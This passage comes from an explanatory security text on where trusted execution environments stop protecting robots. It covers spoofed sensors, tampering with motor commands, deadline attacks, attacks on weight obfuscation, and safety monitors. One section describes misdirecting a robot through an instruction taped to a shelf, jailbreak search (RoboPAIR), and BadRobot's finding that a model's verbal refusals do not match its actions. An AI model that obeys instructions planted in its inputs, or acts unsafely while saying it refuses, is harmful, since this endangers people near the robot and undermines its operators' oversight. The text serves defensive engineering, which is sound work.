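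Following one control cycle shows where the TEE's protection begins and ends. The robot repeats this cycle every 20 milliseconds (ms). The times in the table are invented, and we assume for now that the whole model fits inside the TEE.

| Step | Time | Does an ordinary TEE protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes a picture | 3 ms | No |
| The operating system copies the picture to the program | 1 ms | No |
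| The model chooses a speed and direction | 10 ms | Yes |
| The operating system sends the command to the motor controller | 1 ms | No |
| The motor controller adjusts the motors | 1 ms | No |

The cycle takes 16 ms, which leaves 4 ms to spare. The TEE covers only the 10 ms in the middle, where it protects the model's computation but not its timing.

### False sensor data

An intruder who controls the operating system can give the program an old or fake camera image. Attestation doesn't reveal this because the camera's driver is not part of the measured program.

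A trusted input path prevents it by taking control of the sensor away from the ordinary operating system. On suitable Arm chips, TrustZone can reserve a device for the secure world, so only software there can control it or receive its interrupts. SGX can't do this because it leaves devices and interrupts to the operating system, as Habeeb and Chen explain in *Ringmaster* (2026). They built a drone on which a small protected operating system controls the LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser.

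The sensor's driver then becomes part of the TCB. Habeeb and Chen found that drivers for simple connections, such as serial ports, are often small. Cameras need much more software. For a drone with a camera, Habeeb and Chen suggest leaving the vision program in Linux and having it send only high-level goals to the flight controller. The robot maker can't easily do the same, because its model steers directly from the camera images.

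A trusted path also can't help if an attacker feeds the sensor false signals. Feng and colleagues describe how false laser signals can hide obstacles from a LiDAR and how false GPS signals can give a robot the wrong position. The trusted path would deliver the resulting readings unaltered. Comparing independent measurements, such as GPS position and wheel rotation, can expose some of these attacks.

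### Commands on the way to the motors

Once a command leaves the TEE, the operating system can change it, drop it or send a different one. On Habeeb and Chen's drone, a Raspberry Pi computer plans the route and sends commands over a serial cable to a separate autopilot, which keeps the drone stable. In a test without their protection, any program on the Raspberry Pi could crash the drone by telling the autopilot to shut off the motors. Putting only the route planner in a TEE would not have prevented this, so they also gave the protected operating system sole control of the serial port.

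Dangerous commands are hard to filter out. The drone uses MAVLink, a common protocol with more than 300 commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) reports that researchers have crashed drones with MAVLink commands that looked harmless.

A trusted output path ends where the wire leaves the chip, so someone who can reach the wiring can still insert commands. The motor controller could prevent this by requiring a cryptographic tag and a counter on every command, but it would need its own key and enough computing power to check them.

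Few machines in use have such paths. Habeeb and Chen observe that deployed robots, vehicles and similar systems seem to use TEEs mostly for secure boot and cryptography.

### Missing a 20-millisecond deadline

The operating system can also delay or stop the protected program, and Intel and AMD do not claim to prevent this. A robot moving at 2 meters per second could then keep following its last command.

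An attacker can make the robot miss its deadline by slowing the program down without stopping it. In the example, 12 of the 16 ms depend on the main processor. If the attacker halves the processor's clock speed, those 12 ms become 24 and the cycle takes 28 ms, 8 ms past the deadline. The robot reacts too late, even though the TEE has kept every secret and every calculation is correct.

Engineers therefore need to know the longest possible delay. If the robot is moving at 2 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared, it needs 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 meter to stop. Every second of delay adds 2 meters. The robot has to react when a person is 1.1 meters away if the maximum delay is 50 ms, and about 3 meters away if it is 999 ms.

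Both delays come from *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX* (Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues, 2025), which measured how late a task started in a TDX virtual machine during hour-long tests. The longest delay was 50 ms when the machine was otherwise idle and 999 ms when it was busy. Without a virtual machine or a TEE, the longest delay on an idle server was under 0.02 ms.

TDX was probably not the main cause of the longest delays, because an ordinary virtual machine had one of 990 ms even when idle. But TDX did raise the average delay on an idle machine from 0.026 to 0.137 ms. The most extreme delay was with SGX, where a task in an enclave once started more than 18 minutes late under heavy memory load, and none of these delays involved an attacker.

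Yuhala and colleagues conclude that strict timing guarantees are "theoretically infeasible" in SGX and TDX because the host decides when a program runs. An SGX enclave also gets the time from the operating system, so it may be unable to detect a delay. They argue that a cloud customer can often accept this because the provider has a contract to keep the service running, but that argument doesn't apply when an intruder has taken over a robot's operating system.

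### Guaranteed processor time with RT-TEE

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed *RT-TEE* to guarantee that a program on an Arm chip gets processor time and access to its devices. The design needs hardware that can control access to every device, a timer that the ordinary operating system can't disable, and a clock that it can't change.

When the timer goes off, the processor leaves Linux and enters the secure world, whatever Linux was doing. A small scheduler there decides what runs next. For the robot, it could reserve 12 ms of every 20 for the control program and give Linux the other 8. Linux's much more complicated scheduler would only divide those 8 ms among Linux's own programs, so it can stay outside the TCB.

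Even when a protected program has processor time, it can't use a sensor while another program is blocking the connection. RT-TEE therefore limits how long ordinary programs can use these connections and checks which device addresses and settings they use. To keep large drivers out of the secure world, it records the messages that a driver sends to a device and replays them when the protected program needs the device.

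Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, report testing RT-TEE against an attacker who had taken over Linux and tried to halve the processor's speed. With ordinary OP-TEE, the TrustZone operating system, a simulated drone went more than 3 meters off course, enough to crash into factory machinery. RT-TEE blocked the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the position error stayed small.

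The team demonstrated only one attack, in a simulator, though they also tested RT-TEE on a real drone. The published code is a research prototype, and its only example of a replayed driver reads a barometer.

RT-TEE is meant to protect a few essential functions, not a whole vehicle. *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022), an article from the team's own university, WashU, gives braking, releasing the accelerator and turning the wheel a little as examples.

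Earlier designs of this kind were hard to use because they gave protected programs little access to networks or files. Habeeb and Chen's system, Ringmaster, lets a protected program place requests for Linux in a shared queue and check for answers later. The program never has to wait, so it can keep working with its own sensors if Linux doesn't respond.

To test this, Habeeb and Chen made an obstacle appear in the drone's path. Without Ringmaster, the drone failed the test when they stopped the route planner. With Ringmaster, it avoided the obstacle even after they had crashed Linux completely. Protected programs transferred data at most 3% more slowly than ordinary ones. The protected operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux.

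Protected code can also cause delays itself. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) deals with secure-world services that can't be interrupted, so they block the clock signal a real-time operating system needs to meet its deadlines.

### Models too large for the TEE

The drone's route planner was a small program, but a robot's control model can take up several gigabytes. On-board TEEs usually have too little protected memory for such a model, and they can't use the GPU securely. Developers can't simply move the model to a server either, because robots and self-driving cars need fast responses and constant availability, as Saini, Jiang and Liu note in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026).

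Researchers have therefore tried splitting models between the TEE and an unprotected GPU. Early designs kept the most sensitive layers in the TEE and the rest on the GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) showed that attackers could use the exposed layers to help copy the model's behavior and find out whether particular examples were in its training data.

Newer versions disguise the weights instead. Most of a model's work is multiplying an input X by a matrix of weights W. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix to multiply with, then corrects the result.

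Adding a completely random matrix R to the weights W would hide them well. The GPU would return X(W + R), and the TEE would have to subtract XR. But calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE would gain nothing by using the GPU. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that practical schemes therefore use simpler disguises, such as reordering the columns of W and multiplying each by a secret number.

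These disguises are weak if the robot maker started from a public model and trained it further, because further training usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and the robot maker's version has (3.1, 4) and (5, 0.2). The TEE multiplies the secret columns by 2 and 3 and swaps them, so the GPU receives (15, 0.6) and (6.2, 8). The column (15, 0.6) points in almost the same direction as the public column (5, 0). An attacker who shrinks it to the length of that public column gets about (5, 0.2), which is the secret column.

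A scheme called ArrowCloak is meant to prevent this by also adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Because the same vector affects every column, they could estimate its direction from the whole matrix and remove it. They needed only the disguised weights and the public model. Their copies of image and text classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

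Using more secret vectors made the copies worse. With 512 of them, a copied text classifier agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs. But more vectors also add to the TEE's work, which splitting the model was meant to reduce.

Zhou and colleagues found a weakness shared by several leading schemes, including ArrowCloak, and built a single attack that works on them. They also proposed a stronger disguise, which left the attacker's copies about as accurate as copies made without seeing any weights. However, they tested the disguise only against their own attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

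Saini and colleagues attacked a different shortcut without needing a public model. Some schemes hide the data sent to the GPU with random noise. To save time, the TEE prepares a few secret noise vectors in advance and mixes them in new proportions for each use. With two such vectors in three-dimensional space, every mixture lies in the same plane, so an attacker who sees enough mixtures can find the plane. The same method works in the thousands of dimensions that real models use. The attack took about six minutes to recover the secrets protecting one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

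The same shortcut also undermines checks on the GPU's work. Some systems mix in test inputs whose answers the TEE already has. Saini and colleagues could identify these inputs because they were mixtures of a few fixed vectors. An attacker who can identify them can answer them correctly and falsify everything else. This could be worse for a robot than theft of the model, because a compromised operating system could change the robot's movements while the checks still passed.

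None of these studies attacked a model that controls a robot. But they all assumed that the TEE itself was secure, so a better TEE of the same size would not stop the attacks.

### TEEs for on-board accelerators

A better solution is to extend the TEE to the GPU or other accelerator, so nothing has to be disguised. Tesla's Autopilot computer partly does this by decrypting its model only inside the neural-network processor.

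This kind of protection is still uncommon on devices. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues write that mature GPU TEEs are largely limited to NVIDIA's recent server products. Wang and colleagues surveyed 51 accelerator TEEs and found that 43 support only one type of accelerator and 40 support only one processor architecture. Only 12 have public source code, so the others are hard to adapt to a new robot computer.

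Eleven of the designs are for Arm chips whose accelerators share main memory with the processor, as they do in many small devices. Some use TrustZone's existing access controls and need no new hardware, so a manufacturer could in principle add them to chips already in use. But many of the surveyed designs don't encrypt memory, so they would not protect the weights from an owner who taps the memory wires.

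### A fooled model with a valid report

Even if the whole model ran in a perfect TEE, someone could still misdirect the robot through its inputs. Suppose a visitor tapes a sheet of paper to a warehouse shelf with an instruction for the robot. The camera takes an accurate picture, and a trusted path delivers it to the model unchanged. The model follows the instruction, and the robot drives somewhere it shouldn't. The attestation report is still valid because the right program is running unaltered.

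*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with robots that use language and vision models. Text and images can now cause physical actions, so an attacker may not need to break into the motor controller or any other part of the robot.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also work on robots. Liu, Guo and colleagues cite RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for prompts that make a robot behave unsafely, and BadRobot, which found that a model's verbal refusals don't reliably match its actions. Feng and colleagues add that an instruction can lead to a dangerous movement without containing any harmful language. A filter that checks only the words would miss such an instruction.

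After an accident, a TEE can help investigators by proving which model was running. Preventing an accident requires checking what the robot is about to do, and the check has to finish before the next command is due.

### Monitors and security chips

A simple monitor could enforce a rule such as "no faster than 0.5 meters per second within 3 meters of a person". If the model outputs a command to move at 2 meters per second, the monitor lowers the speed to 0.5, whether the command came from a jailbreak or an ordinary error. The monitor needs its own way to measure the distance, because otherwise a false camera image could cause both the monitor and the model to fail.

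A TEE is a good place for such a monitor, which is much smaller than the model. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) presents Contego-TEE, which uses TrustZone to check commands against fixed rules before they reach the motors. A prototype ran on a small robotic vehicle.

Switching into the secure world for every command takes time, so *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) uses game theory to choose which commands to check. If a monitor checked half of all commands at random, five false commands in a row would all go unchecked about 3% of the time. But a single false command would go unchecked half the time, and one may be enough to cause an accident.

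Abela and colleagues propose RV-TEE, which combines a monitor with a separate security chip. Despite the name, the monitor runs in the ordinary operating system, so an intruder with full control of the operating system can also control the monitor. Abela and colleagues leave the option of moving it into the TEE for future work, because a TEE has limited resources and should contain only well-established code.

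The security chip makes it harder for such an intruder to hide what happened. It holds a long random key, and the company keeps a copy elsewhere. The chip computes an authentication code for each log entry with the next piece of the key, then erases that piece. An intruder who takes over later can't forge codes for earlier entries, because those pieces no longer exist on the robot. The company can use its copy of the key to find any entry that someone has changed or removed.

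Abela and colleagues connected their monitor to ROS, widely used software that carries messages between a robot's programs. The original version of ROS lets any program read or send messages on any channel, so a monitor that checks those messages could be useful. The rest of the system was still in development when they described it in 2023.

### Stops that don't need the main computer

Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands. On the warehouse robot, a laser scanner could be wired directly to a switch that cuts power to the motors when something comes too close. The brakes should close when they lose power, so a cut cable also stops the robot. No software on the main computer could then override the stop, whether or not it ran in a TEE.

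A watchdog timer limits the damage if the operating system halts the control program. The program sends the timer a signal in every cycle, and if none arrives for 60 ms, the timer stops the robot. At 2 meters per second, the robot travels 12 centimeters before it starts to brake. However, a jailbroken model can keep sending the signal on time. The scanner would still prevent many collisions in that case, but not other harm, such as filming people or delivering a package to the wrong person.

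Stopping can also do harm. Anyone who can block the scanner can stop the robot, and a warehouse full of stopped robots is expensive. A drone that cuts power to its motors falls, and a car that brakes suddenly on a highway may be hit from behind. These machines need a backup controller with its own sensors, power and guaranteed processor time that can land the drone or steer the car to the roadside.
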